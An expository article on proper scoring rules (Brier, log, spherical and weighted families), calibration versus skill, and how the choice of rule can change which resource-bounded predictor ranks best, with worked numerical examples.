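# Choosing a Scoring Rule to Define Good Prediction for Resource-Bounded Agents

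## What does a proper scoring rule guarantee, and what does it leave open?

A scoring rule is a function that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70%, the function assigns a score based on that forecast and whether it rains. Meteorologists developed scoring rules to check weather forecasts, economists use them to elicit people's beliefs, and machine-learning researchers train models by minimising them. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters can't improve the score they expect by reporting a probability other than the one they believe.

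There are infinitely many proper scoring rules. All of them rank a perfect forecaster first, but they can rank imperfect ones differently. People, weather models and neural networks all work with limited time, memory and data, so in practice they are all imperfect, and which of two predictors is better can depend on which proper rule is used to score them.

The subject began with Brier (1950), who warned in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that it is often easier to work out how a forecast would affect the verification score than to analyse the weather, and that this may lead forecasters to "hedge", or forecast something other than what they expect. To counter this, Brier proposed asking for probabilities and scoring them by squared error. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits John McCarthy with the first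 clear statement of the general idea, in 1956. The term "proper" apparently came from Winkler and Murphy in 1968, according to *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005).

### Three scores and a two-line proof

Take an event that either happens or doesn't. A probability forecast is a number q between 0 and 1, the stated chance that it happens. Here every score is a loss, so lower is better. (Gneiting and Raftery, like many older writers, use rewards, which only flips the sign.) Three rules come up again and again:

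| Score | Loss if the event happens | Loss if it doesn't | Losses for a forecast of 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier | (1 − q)² | q² | 0.04 or 0.64 |
| Log | −ln q | −ln(1 − q) | 0.22 or 1.61 |
| Spherical | 1 − q/√(q² + (1 − q)²) | 1 − (1 − q)/√(q² + (1 − q)²) | 0.03 or 0.76 |

Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so his published numbers are twice the ones in this table. Doubling a score or adding a constant to it doesn't change which report is best. The Brier and spherical losses never exceed 1, but the log loss has no upper limit and is infinite when someone gives probability zero to an event that then happens.

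Now suppose the forecaster believes the chance is p but reports q. Their expected loss, L(p, q), is p times the loss if the event happens plus (1 − p) times the loss if it doesn't. A rule is proper if L(p, p) ≤ L(p, q) for every p and q, so that honesty is never beaten. It is *strictly* proper if any report other than p does worse. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines of algebra:

L(p, q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p

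= p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only at q = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The spherical score, named for scaling the forecast vector to length one, is strictly proper too. Apart from the constant, its expected loss is minus the dot product of (p, 1 − p) with the unit vector along (q, 1 − q). That product is largest when the two vectors point the same way, which happens only at q = p.

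Some sensible-looking scores are not proper. One is absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the outcome, as the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) ask students to show. For someone who believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected error is p + q(1 − 2p). This is linear in q, so reporting either 0 or 1 always minimizes it. Someone who believes 70% expects to lose 0.42 by reporting 70% and only 0.30 by reporting 100%.

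Some rules are proper without being strictly proper. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, construct many such rules from decision problems by having someone act as if the forecast were true and scoring the forecaster by that person's loss. For example, if carrying an umbrella is a loss of 0.3 and getting soaked is a loss of 1, a person who trusts the forecast carries the umbrella whenever the stated chance of rain is above 30%. Honest reporting is then optimal, but a forecaster who believes the chance is 40% gets the same score by reporting 90%, because the person carries the umbrella either way.

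Properness gives a guarantee about accuracy as well as honesty. If it rains each day independently with chance p, and one forecaster always says p while another always says q, their average losses settle at L(p, p) and L(p, q). In the long run the first forecaster wins under every strictly proper rule. The guarantee is fairly easy to break, though. Meteorologists like to report "skill scores", which rescale a forecaster's average score against that of a reference forecast, and Gneiting and Raftery point out that these are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. (For the Brier version the gain from hedging fades as the number of forecasts grows.)

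What properness can't do is improve the belief. A forecaster who sincerely believes something silly minimises their expected loss by reporting the silly thing.

### The expected-loss curve and the divergence

The proof above split the expected loss into a part that remains even when the forecaster reports honestly, called the entropy, and a part that comes from misreporting, called the divergence. Every proper rule allows the same split.

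The first part is the expected loss of an honest report, H(p) = L(p, p). Its graph against p is the *expected-loss curve*, which many authors call the entropy of the rule. For the Brier score the curve is p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and 0.25 when p is 0.5. For the log score it is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the Shannon entropy.

The second part is the *divergence*, D(p, q) = L(p, q) − H(p), the extra expected loss from reporting q when the probability is p. Dawid and Musio give the two standard cases:

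- Brier: D(p, q) = (p − q)²
- Log: D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), the Kullback-Leibler divergence

A forecaster who believes 70% and says 90% adds 0.04 to an expected Brier loss of 0.21, or 0.15 to an expected log loss of 0.61. One who believes 90% and says 70% adds the same 0.04 under the Brier score but 0.12 under the log score. Swapping the belief and the report can therefore change the added loss, or divergence, so it is not always a distance in the ordinary sense.

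If the report q is fixed and p varies, the expected loss L(p, q) is a straight line in p, because it is a weighted average of two fixed numbers. The line touches the expected-loss curve at p = q, and properness means that it never goes below the curve. The line is therefore tangent to the curve at q, and the divergence is the vertical gap between the two at p.

Conversely, any concave curve (one that bends downwards) yields a proper rule through its tangents, and a strictly concave curve yields a strictly proper rule. Gneiting and Raftery prove this in a much more general setting, building on work by McCarthy and the statistician Leonard Savage. There are so many proper rules because choosing one amounts to choosing a concave curve, or equivalently a weight function that sets how sharply the curve bends at each probability.

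### Calibration is not skill

People often judge forecasters by *calibration* instead, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they said 70%, and likewise for the other probabilities they state. Calibration is useful but very easy to achieve.

Perfect calibration can take little skill, as Brier's own data show. In a run of ten forecasts that he tabulated, it rained three times. A forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another and said 30% every day would have been perfectly calibrated, since it rained on 30% of those days. Their Brier score would have been 0.21 on the scale used here, which is p(1 − p) at p = 0.3. The actual forecaster, who did distinguish between days, scored about 0.095. A forecaster who said 20% every day, based on past records, would have scored 0.22, and the extra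 0.01 is the divergence (0.3 − 0.2)².

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give an even starker example, in which it rains on every odd day and never on even days. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0%, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated in the long run, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second a score of 0.25. Foster and Hart explain the difference with an old decomposition of the Brier score into the sum of a calibration term and a *refinement* term. Both terms are computed by grouping days with the same forecast into bins. The calibration term is the average squared gap between each bin's forecast and the frequency of rain in that bin. The refinement term is the average variance of the weather within the bins, so it is low when a forecaster groups similar days together. A third forecaster, who alternates between 75% and 25%, has a refinement term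 of 0 because the weather is the same on all days within each bin, and a calibration term of 1/16 because each forecast is off by 25 percentage points.

A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a randomised procedure can achieve calibration in the long run against any sequence of outcomes. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) therefore concludes that calibration alone can't separate expertise from uninformative procedures. A strictly proper score is a better test because it rewards forecasters for separating days when rain is more likely from days when it is less likely, as well as for giving each group the right probability.

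### Forecasters who run out of arithmetic

So far, the forecaster has been uncertain about the weather because of missing information. A *resource-bounded predictor* is a forecaster that has limited computing time, memory or data, or that, like a small neural network, can represent only a limited set of functions. Some of these limits cause uncertainty even when no information is missing.

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) gives a good example. Two friends are out walking when a car passes with the licence plate 7614829. One bets that the number is composite and offers the other 10 to 1. Neither can factor a seven-digit number in their head, but the second friend knows the prime number theorem, which implies that about 1/ln n of the numbers near n are prime, or about 0.06 here. The number is odd, which doubles the chance that it is prime. It is also not divisible by 3 or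 5, which multiplies the chance by 3/2 and 5/4, giving about 22% (nearer 24% without the rounding). At 10 to 1, the bet is worth taking if the chance is above 1 in 11, so the second friend takes it but loses, because 7614829 = 271 × 28099.

On the usual account of probability there was nothing to estimate. The digits on the plate settle the matter completely, so the probability that the number is prime was 0 all along. Kosoy's point is that real uncertainty comes from limited computation as well as from missing information, and 22% is a reasonable answer for someone with that much arithmetic and no more. (Kosoy goes on to build a formal theory of such estimates, with squared error as the measure of quality.)

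The score has to grade a method over a population of questions, so the friend shouldn't be graded on this one plate. Someone who skipped the divisibility checks and said 6% would have got a better Brier score on it, 0.004 against the friend's 0.05. But nearly 24% of numbers about this size that pass the same three checks are prime, and saying 6% for each of them raises the average Brier score by 0.03 compared with saying 24%.

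More computation doesn't move the estimate steadily towards the truth, either. Testing 7 would have raised the estimate to about 28%, since 7 doesn't divide the number. Each further prime that failed to divide it would have raised the estimate again, to over 60% by the time the friend reached 271, which does divide the number and would have dropped the estimate to zero. Each estimate would have been sensible given the arithmetic done so far, even though the estimates kept moving away from the right answer until the friend tested 271.

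### Ranking forecasters who all miss

Properness is a condition on different reports of a single belief. It makes the divergence zero at q = p, and strict properness makes it zero only there. How fast the divergence grows away from that point depends on the rule. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) similarly notes that strict propriety makes the ideal forecast the unique optimum but guarantees nothing about forecasts near it, and that in practice nobody has the ideal forecast to compare with.

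Strictly proper scoring rules can rank two inaccurate forecasts differently. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 20%. Their Brier divergences are 0.0081 and 0.0100, so the first forecaster does better under the Brier score. Their log divergences are about 0.144 and 0.037, so the second does much better under the log score. The spherical score gives the same ranking as Brier. All three rules are strictly proper, so a forecast of 10% would get the best expected score under each.

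More data would not resolve the disagreement, because these are expected losses and the average losses would converge to them. Waghmare and Ziegel make the general point that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. Perfect calibration doesn't resolve the disagreement either. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) construct a ten-period sequence with two perfectly calibrated forecasters, where the second does at least as well as the first by the Brier score but worse by the spherical score. Their scores differ only because they sort the periods into bins differently, and different rules can score the same sorting differently.

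Which of two imperfect forecasters is the better estimator can depend on the scoring rule, and Waghmare and Ziegel say that whoever compares them has no alternative but to choose the rule with the application in mind. Imperfect forecasts are the normal case for resource-bounded predictors. Someone doing mental arithmetic on licence plates will rarely reach the probabilities of zero or one that a perfect forecaster would report, and neither will a rival with the same limits.

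## How do the Brier, log and weighted scores differ?

Proper scoring rules differ in how much weight they give to different decisions that people might base on a forecast. One person carries an umbrella if the chance of rain is above 30%, while another calls off an outdoor wedding only if it is above 80%. Changing the forecast from 40% to 60% affects neither decision, but it matters to someone whose cut-off is 50%. Every proper rule for a yes-or-no event amounts to a weighted sum of the losses of many such people, and two rules differ only in the weight they give each cut-off.

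### Adding up simple decisions

When someone decides whether to act, acting is a false alarm if the event doesn't happen, and not acting is a miss if it does. We can scale the losses from these two errors to add up to 1, so that a false alarm has a loss of t and a miss has a loss of 1 − t. Someone who believes the chance of the event is p expects to lose (1 − p)t by acting and p(1 − t) by not acting. These are equal at p = t, so it is best to act when p is above t. In the umbrella example from the last section, the threshold t is 0.3, so carrying the umbrella on a dry day loses 0.3, and leaving it at home on a wet day loses 0.7 more than carrying it.

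Suppose this person acts whenever the forecast q is above t, and the forecaster's score is the person's loss. This *threshold loss* is 1 − t after a miss, t after a false alarm and 0 otherwise. Like the umbrella score, it is proper but not strictly proper.

To get other rules, add up the threshold losses for every t between 0 and 1, using a weight function w(t) that is never negative. If the event happens, the people who missed it are those with thresholds above q. If it doesn't, the people who acted for nothing are those with thresholds below q. The total losses are therefore:

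- Event happens: ℓ₁(q) = ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt, from t = q to t = 1
- Event doesn't happen: ℓ₀(q) = ∫ t w(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = q

An honest forecast minimises every threshold loss in expectation, so it also minimises the weighted sum.

More surprisingly, there are essentially no other proper rules, apart from adding constants to these. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved this for smooth rules in 1966, and Schervish generalised it in 1989 to cover rules with all their weight at a few thresholds. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, give a short proof of the smooth case. The expected loss is pℓ₁(q) + (1 − p)ℓ₀(q). If the rule is proper, the slope of this in q must be zero at q = p, whatever p is:

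pℓ₁′(p) + (1 − p)ℓ₀′(p) = 0, so −ℓ₁′(p)/(1 − p) = ℓ₀′(p)/p

We write w(p) for the common value. Then ℓ₁′(q) = −(1 − q)w(q) and ℓ₀′(q) = q w(q), and integrating gives the two formulas above. The slope of the expected loss at any report q is then (q − p)w(q). If w is positive everywhere, the expected loss falls until q reaches p and rises afterwards, so the rule is strictly proper. If w were negative somewhere, a forecaster whose belief lay there could lower their expected loss by reporting something else.

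With w(t) = 1, the integrals are (1 − q)²/2 and q²/2. These are half the Brier score, so the Brier score has a constant weight of 2. With w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), a factor cancels in each integral. The integral of 1/t from q to 1 is −ln q, and the integral of 1/(1 − t) from 0 to q is −ln(1 − q). Together these make up the log score. For other smooth rules, *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) gives the weight as minus the second derivative of the expected-loss curve. For the spherical score, the weight is (t² + (1 − t)²)^(−3/2).

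### Whose decisions count

Choosing a rule therefore means choosing which decisions the forecasts should serve. A large weight at some threshold can mean that many people have that threshold, or that a few people with a lot at stake do. The table gives the weights of the three familiar rules. Weights can be compared only within a column, because doubling a score doubles its weights without changing how it ranks forecasts.

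| Threshold | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Brier weight | Log weight | Spherical weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 9 | 2 | 11 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 99 | 2 | 101 | 1.03 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2 | 1,001 | 1.003 |

The Brier score gives equal weight to each percentage point of the decision threshold. The log score gives equal weight to each doubling of how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, so decisions in which a miss is 1,000 to 2,000 times as bad count as much in total as those in which it is one to two times as bad. Under the Brier score, the first group counts about 1/330 as much as the second.

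These weights explain why the Brier and log scores in the last section ranked forecasts of 1% and 20% differently for an event with a 10% chance. The 1% forecast misleads people with thresholds between 1% and 10%, who should act but don't, while the 20% forecast misleads people with thresholds between 10% and 20%, who act but shouldn't. The Brier score weights every threshold equally, so the 20% forecast does slightly worse because it misleads people over a slightly wider range of thresholds. The log score gives a weight of about 51 to a threshold of 2% and only about 8 to a threshold of 15%, so the 1% forecast does much worse.

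A *Murphy diagram* makes the same comparison for real forecasts by plotting each forecaster's average threshold loss against the threshold. The Brier score is twice the area under the curve. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) named the diagram after Allan Murphy, a meteorologist who drew similar plots in the 1970s. If one forecaster's curve is lower everywhere, that forecaster scores better under every proper rule, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out, because any weighted sum of the lower losses is also lower. If the curves cross, some pair of proper rules will disagree about who is better. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) uses the diagrams to compare official and automated thunderstorm forecasts.

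Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, draws a philosophical conclusion from Schervish's theorem. Someone who is 30% confident of rain may not know yet whether they will use that belief to decide about an umbrella, a drive or a bet. They can still value the belief by averaging their losses over the decisions they expect to face, and the average is a proper score. On this view different people should use different rules, and one person may need different rules for different propositions. (Many philosophers who value accuracy for its own sake think that a single rule is correct, usually Brier.)

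### Forecasts close to zero

The biggest practical difference between the Brier and log scores concerns events that forecasters thought very unlikely. These are the losses when the event happens:

| Forecast | Brier loss | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.810 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.91 |

If the event happens, lowering the forecast from 1% to 0.1% adds 0.018 to the Brier loss and 2.30 to the log loss. Each further tenfold cut adds another 2.30 to the log loss. The first cut affects people with thresholds between 0.1% and 1%, who would act on the higher forecast but not the lower one. The Brier score gives them less than 1% of its total weight, while the log score gives them a great deal because a miss is at least 99 times as bad for them as a false alarm.

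Honest forecasters can still report low probabilities despite the heavy penalty. Someone who believes 0.1% expects to incur the 6.91 penalty once in a thousand times, which adds about 0.007 to their expected loss. The penalty causes trouble when the belief is wrong. Over a hundred forecasts, one badly wrong forecast can add at most 0.01 to the average Brier score, but it can add any amount to the average log score. Merkle and Steyvers note in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* that a forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens can never recover under the log score, which some writers count as a defect and others as a merit.

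Whether a score has an upper limit depends on how fast the weight grows near 0 and 1. A forecast of zero for an event that happens loses the integral of (1 − t)w(t) over all thresholds. This is finite for the Brier score but infinite for the log score, because the area under 1/t near zero is infinite. The loss can stay finite even when the weight rises to infinity. With w(t) = 1/√(t(1 − t)), for example, the worst possible loss is π/2, or about 1.57. By contrast, the loss implicit in boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many simple classifiers, has no upper limit. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen show that on the probability scale, a forecast of q loses √((1 − q)/q) when the event happens, which is already about 32 for a forecast of 0.001.

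### The price of a small error

The weight function also sets the price of small errors. A report of q when the probability is p misleads only the people with thresholds between p and q, and each of them loses |t − p| in expectation. The divergence is therefore the integral of |t − p|w(t) between p and q. If q is close to p, the weight hardly changes over that range, which leaves

D(p, q) ≈ ½ w(p)(q − p)²

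When the true probability is p, a small error in the report therefore adds an expected loss of about half the weight at p times the square of the error. Curvature matters because the more sharply the expected-loss curve bends at p, the faster the tangent lines at nearby reports diverge from it.

Under the Brier score, the penalty for an error of one percentage point is always 0.0001. Under the log score, it is 0.0002 at a probability of 50% and about 0.0005 at 10%. At 1%, the approximation is inaccurate because the log weight changes a lot within a single percentage point. If the true probability is 1%, the penalty is 0.003 for reporting 2% and infinite for reporting 0%.

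The direction of an error can therefore matter as well as its size. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) compares errors of equal size on either side of the true probability. Both reports get the same expected Brier score, but the one nearer 50% gets a better expected log score and the more extreme one gets a better expected spherical score. For an event with a 10% chance, reports of 5% and 15% both have a Brier divergence of 0.0025. Their log divergences are 0.021 and 0.011, and their spherical divergences are 0.0015 and 0.0019. This fits the weights in the table above, since the log weight rises and the spherical weight falls as the probability approaches zero.

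### Weights for a particular purpose

There is no need to stick to these three rules. Buja and his co-authors propose the *beta family*, with weights

w(t) = t^(α − 1) (1 − t)^(β − 1)

and two adjustable numbers, α and β. The log score has α = β = 0, the Brier score has α = β = 1 (up to the factor of 2), and boosting loss has α = β = −½. As α and β grow together, the weight piles up around 50%, and in the limit the score only records whether the forecast was on the right side of 50%.

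Unequal values of α and β suit problems in which misses and false alarms are not equally bad. When both are positive, the average threshold is α/(α + β), so α = 1 and β = 3 give an average of 25%, the threshold at which a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm. The loss is then (1 − q)⁴/4 if the event happens and q²/2 − 2q³/3 + q⁴/4 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong loses 1/4, while one who says 100% and is wrong loses 1/12. The rule is still strictly proper, so this asymmetry gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate.

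Setting α = 30 and β = 90 keeps the average at 25% but puts nearly all the weight close to it. Merkle and Steyvers describe this rule as "practically non-strict": a forecaster who always says 85% gets almost the same score as one who always says 50%. A narrow weight suits only someone who knows their decision threshold precisely. Buja and colleagues suggest that when the threshold is uncertain, the weight should cover the whole range of plausible values. Merkle and Steyvers also applied the family to forecasts of world events, and the ranking of forecasters changed considerably with α and β.

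One can also derive a scoring rule from a user's costs instead of choosing a family of rules. Suppose a fruit grower worried about frost can do nothing, cover the blossom or run heaters. Doing nothing costs 10 if there is a frost and 0 if there isn't, covering costs 4 if there is a frost and 1 if there isn't, and heating costs 3 either way. The grower should do nothing when the chance of frost is below 1/7, cover when it is between 1/7 and 2/3, and heat when it is above 2/3. Scoring the forecaster by the grower's cost gives a proper rule with a weight of 7 at 1/7, a weight of 3 at 2/3 and none elsewhere. Averaging over many growers with different costs would smooth out the weights and could make the rule strictly proper.

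Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, credit earlier work with the general result that every decision problem with bounded payoffs yields a bounded proper rule, and that every bounded proper rule comes from such a problem. The second part holds because any such rule defines a decision problem in which the actions are the possible reports and the payoff is the score. Although this leaves many rules to choose from, Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, find surprisingly little research on which one to use, and say that most people use one of a few standard rules. They credit Johnstone and colleagues (2011) with building rules directly from a decision maker's utility function.

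Some authors use "weighted" in another sense. *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules* (Forbes, 2012) studies families of scoring rules that add a baseline forecast, such as a market price, at which the expected-loss curve peaks. The Brier and log scores have an implicit baseline of 50% for a yes-or-no event.

### Weighting by what happened

All the weights so far depend on the threshold, and someone has to fix them before the outcome is known. A tempting alternative is to give more weight to cases in which something important happened, for example by multiplying the loss by 9 whenever there is a storm. That rule is no longer proper. Take a forecaster who believes the chance of a storm is 10% and reports q under the Brier score. Their expected loss is

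9 × 0.1 × (1 − q)² + 0.9 × q² = 0.9(1 − q)² + 0.9q²

This is smallest at q = 0.5. The forecaster expects to lose 0.738 by reporting 10% and only 0.45 by reporting 50%.

If the multiplier is k, the best report is kp/(kp + 1 − p), whichever strictly proper score it multiplies. *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-consistency* (2025) likewise finds that weighting by outcome elicits the true probability only if the weights are equal. The weight function w(t) avoids this problem because it multiplies both the misses and the false alarms at a threshold, so acting is still best when p is above t. The multiplier k applies only to misses, which makes acting worthwhile at lower probabilities. Anyone who knows k could work back from the report of 50% to the belief of 10%. But if forecasters get a score only when there is a storm, the best report is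 100% whatever they believe, so nobody can recover the belief from the report.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) argue in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that this is roughly how the public judges forecasters, since people tend to ask about forecasts only after a disaster. Six scientists and an official did not warn the public about the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people, and in 2012 an Italian court convicted them of manslaughter. The scientists were acquitted three years later. If forecasters are judged only when a disaster happens, always predicting one becomes a worthwhile strategy.

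*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) warns that even sorting forecasts by outcome is misleading. If a forecaster says 10% on a hundred days and there are storms on ten of them, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but those for the ten stormy days look far too low. Sorting by forecast avoids this because it compares the stated 10% with the frequency of storms over all hundred days.

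Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simulation of 10,000 cases. The quantity to predict is a signal plus noise. Its overall distribution is standard normal, and the noise makes up two thirds of the variance. A "perfect" forecaster knows the signal and the spread of the noise. An "unconditional" forecaster knows only the overall distribution. An "extremist" knows the signal but always adds 2.5 to it. Their forecasts are whole distributions, so Lerch and colleagues score them with the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). The CRPS treats "the quantity is at most z" as a yes-or-no event for every possible level z and adds up the Brier scores.

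| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the top 5% of outcomes. Those outcomes average about 2.1, and only about a third of that is signal, so the perfect forecast centres on roughly 0.7, which is 1.4 too low. The extremist's forecast centres on about 3.2, only 1.1 too high. When signal rather than noise accounts for most of the variation, the perfect forecaster does best on the extreme outcomes too.

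The last column shows the fix that Gneiting and Ranjan proposed in 2011, the *threshold-weighted* CRPS. It still adds up Brier scores over levels z, but with weights that depend on z, here 1 for levels above 1.64 and 0 for the rest. (These are levels of the quantity itself, such as wind speeds, not the probability thresholds from earlier.) Each term is a Brier score for an event fixed in advance, such as "the wind exceeds 100 km/h", so the sum is proper. It also includes the calm days, on which the extremist is penalized for having predicted storms.

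The log score can be repaired in a similar way. The *censored likelihood score* of Diks and colleagues uses the ordinary log score when the outcome falls in the region of interest. Otherwise, the loss is minus the log of the total probability that the forecaster gave to outcomes outside the region. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster again does best, with a loss of 0.164, compared with 0.204 for the unconditional forecaster and 2.205 for the extremist.

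Someone interested in extremes doesn't always need tail-weighted scores. Lerch and colleagues also simulated normally distributed data and tested how well each score could distinguish the correct forecast from one with fatter tails. Tests using the tail-weighted scores generally did no better than tests using the plain log score. The Neyman-Pearson lemma helps to explain why. The most powerful test between two fully specified distributions uses their likelihood ratio, whose logarithm is the difference between their total log scores. But the lemma assumes that one of the two forecasts is exactly right. If both are wrong, the log score and a tail-weighted score can rank them differently however much data there is, so someone who mainly cares about the tail has good reason to use the tail-weighted score.

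## When does the choice of rule change which bounded predictor is best?

Suppose an agent must pick one predictor from a limited set, such as the methods that run in under a second, or the functions that a small neural network can represent. This set is the *benchmark class*. If p(x) is the true probability for question x and q(x) is the forecast, splitting each expected loss into its entropy and its divergence gives

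average loss = average of H(p(x)) + average of D(p(x), q(x))

The first average is the same for every predictor, so the ranking depends only on the second, the average divergence from the true probability. If some predictor in the class always gives the true probability, its average divergence is zero and every strictly proper rule ranks it first. Otherwise, each rule's top-ranked predictor is the one with the smallest average divergence under that rule, so different rules can rank different predictors first.

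### Where every rule agrees

The simplest bounded predictor gives every question the same probability q. Expected loss is linear in the true probability, so the average loss is L(p̄, q), where p̄ is the base rate, the share of questions on which the event happens. Every proper rule therefore makes q = p̄ the best choice. The same argument applies to a predictor that sorts questions into fixed groups and can give each group any probability. The best forecast for each group is the event's frequency in that group under every proper rule.

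A limit on which questions a predictor can tell apart therefore doesn't by itself make scoring rules disagree about which predictor is best. The rules can disagree when the agent has to choose between ways of grouping the questions, or when it can't set each group's probability freely.

The rules also agree when one forecast lies between the other and the truth on every question. For an event with a 10% chance, every strictly proper rule ranks a report of 20% above one of 30%, because the expected loss keeps rising as a report moves away from the truth in one direction. The rules can disagree over a single question only when the two forecasts err on opposite sides of the truth, and the disagreement may cover only a narrow range. For this event, the Brier score ranks a report of 15% below any report between 5% and 10%. Machete proves that the log score must reverse part of that ranking, and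 here it ranks 15% above reports between 5% and about 6.15%.

A less obvious case of agreement is *isotonic regression*, which turns a raw score into probabilities on the sole condition that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Suppose a spam filter scores six emails, and in order from the lowest score to the highest they turn out to be

not spam, spam, not spam, not spam, spam, spam

The *pool-adjacent-violators* algorithm starts by giving each email its own outcome, 0 or 1. Wherever a probability is higher than the next one, the algorithm merges the two neighbours and gives every email in the merged group the group's average outcome. Here the second email (1) merges with the third (0) to give 1/2, and this pair merges with the fourth (0) to give 1/3. The final probabilities are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1.

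The algorithm doesn't need a scoring rule, because the same forecasts are best under every proper one. Suppose two neighbouring groups have frequencies in the wrong order, with the higher frequency at the lower score. If their forecasts differ, moving at least one forecast towards the other also moves it towards its own group's frequency, which never raises the loss under any proper rule. The two forecasts can therefore be made equal without raising the loss, and the best shared forecast is the combined frequency. Brümmer and du Preez (2013) develop this idea into a full proof in *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules*. Ayer and colleagues had proved the result for the log score in 1955, but later general proofs required the loss to be convex in the forecast, which excludes threshold losses. *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2019) extends the method to forecasts of whole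 distributions.

The agreement depends on leaving the shape of the curve free. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) compares the algorithm with calibrators that can only stretch and shift a system's scores. These calibrators have two numbers to adjust, so a better fit at one threshold can mean a worse fit at another, and the best setting depends on the rule. The guarantee for isotonic regression also covers only the data used to fit it, so on new data the same curve may not be best under any rule.

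Finally, if one forecaster knows everything another knows and both use their information correctly, the better-informed one does at least as well on average under every proper rule. Suppose Bob says 30% for a group of days, and Ann can split the group into two equal halves with chances of 10% and 50%. An honest forecaster's expected loss is H(p), so Bob expects a Brier loss of 0.21 on these days and Ann expects the average of 0.09 and 0.25, which is 0.17. Under the log score, Bob expects a loss of 0.61 and Ann expects 0.51. Ann's expected loss is no higher than Bob's under any proper rule because the H(p) curve always bends downwards, so the average of two points on it is never above the curve.

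*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* credits the general theorem to Holzmann and Eulert (2014), and a stronger version to Tsyplakov (2014), in which Ann also beats anyone who uses some or all of her information badly. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) simulates a well-informed forecaster, two who know less, and a pessimist and an optimist who know as much as the first but distort their forecasts. The log score and the CRPS both rank the well-informed forecaster first, while a score that isn't proper ranks the pessimist first.

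### A reversal between two calibrated predictors

Now suppose that neither predictor's information includes the other's. An agent faces four equally common kinds of question and has time to learn only one distinction. Predictor A can tell the last two kinds apart but not the first two, and predictor B can do the reverse.

| Kind of question | True probability | Predictor A | Predictor B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
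| 1 | 0.001 | 0.051 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.101 | 0.051 | 0.101 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.5 |

Both predictors are perfectly calibrated, since each gives the average frequency to the kinds it can't separate. Their regret, measured against a forecaster who knows all four probabilities, is the average divergence:

| Rule | Regret of A | Regret of B | Better predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
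| Brier | 0.00125 | 0.0018 | A |
| Spherical | 0.0007 | 0.0025 | A |
| Log | 0.017 | 0.0036 | B |

A's errors are 0.05 on two kinds of question, and B's are 0.06 on the other two. The Brier score depends only on the size of the errors, so A does better. The log score penalizes errors in probabilities near 5% much more heavily than errors in probabilities near 50%, so B does better by a wide margin. About 70% of A's log regret comes from questions of kind 1, where A assigns a probability of 5.1% to events that happen one time in a thousand.

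A rule's weight function determines which predictor wins. Predictor A misleads only people with thresholds between 0.1% and 10.1%. Its extra loss, plotted against the threshold, is a triangle over that range, with a peak of 0.0125 at 5.1%. B's triangle runs from 44% to 56% and peaks at 0.015. The area of A's triangle is 0.000625, and B's is 1.44 times as large, at 0.0009. B therefore wins under any rule whose average weight over A's triangle is more than 1.44 times its average weight over B's, with each threshold counted in proportion to the triangle's height there. The averages for A and B are 2 and 2 under the Brier score, about 1.2 and 2.8 under the spherical score, and about 27 and 4 under the log score, so of these three rules, B wins only under the log score.

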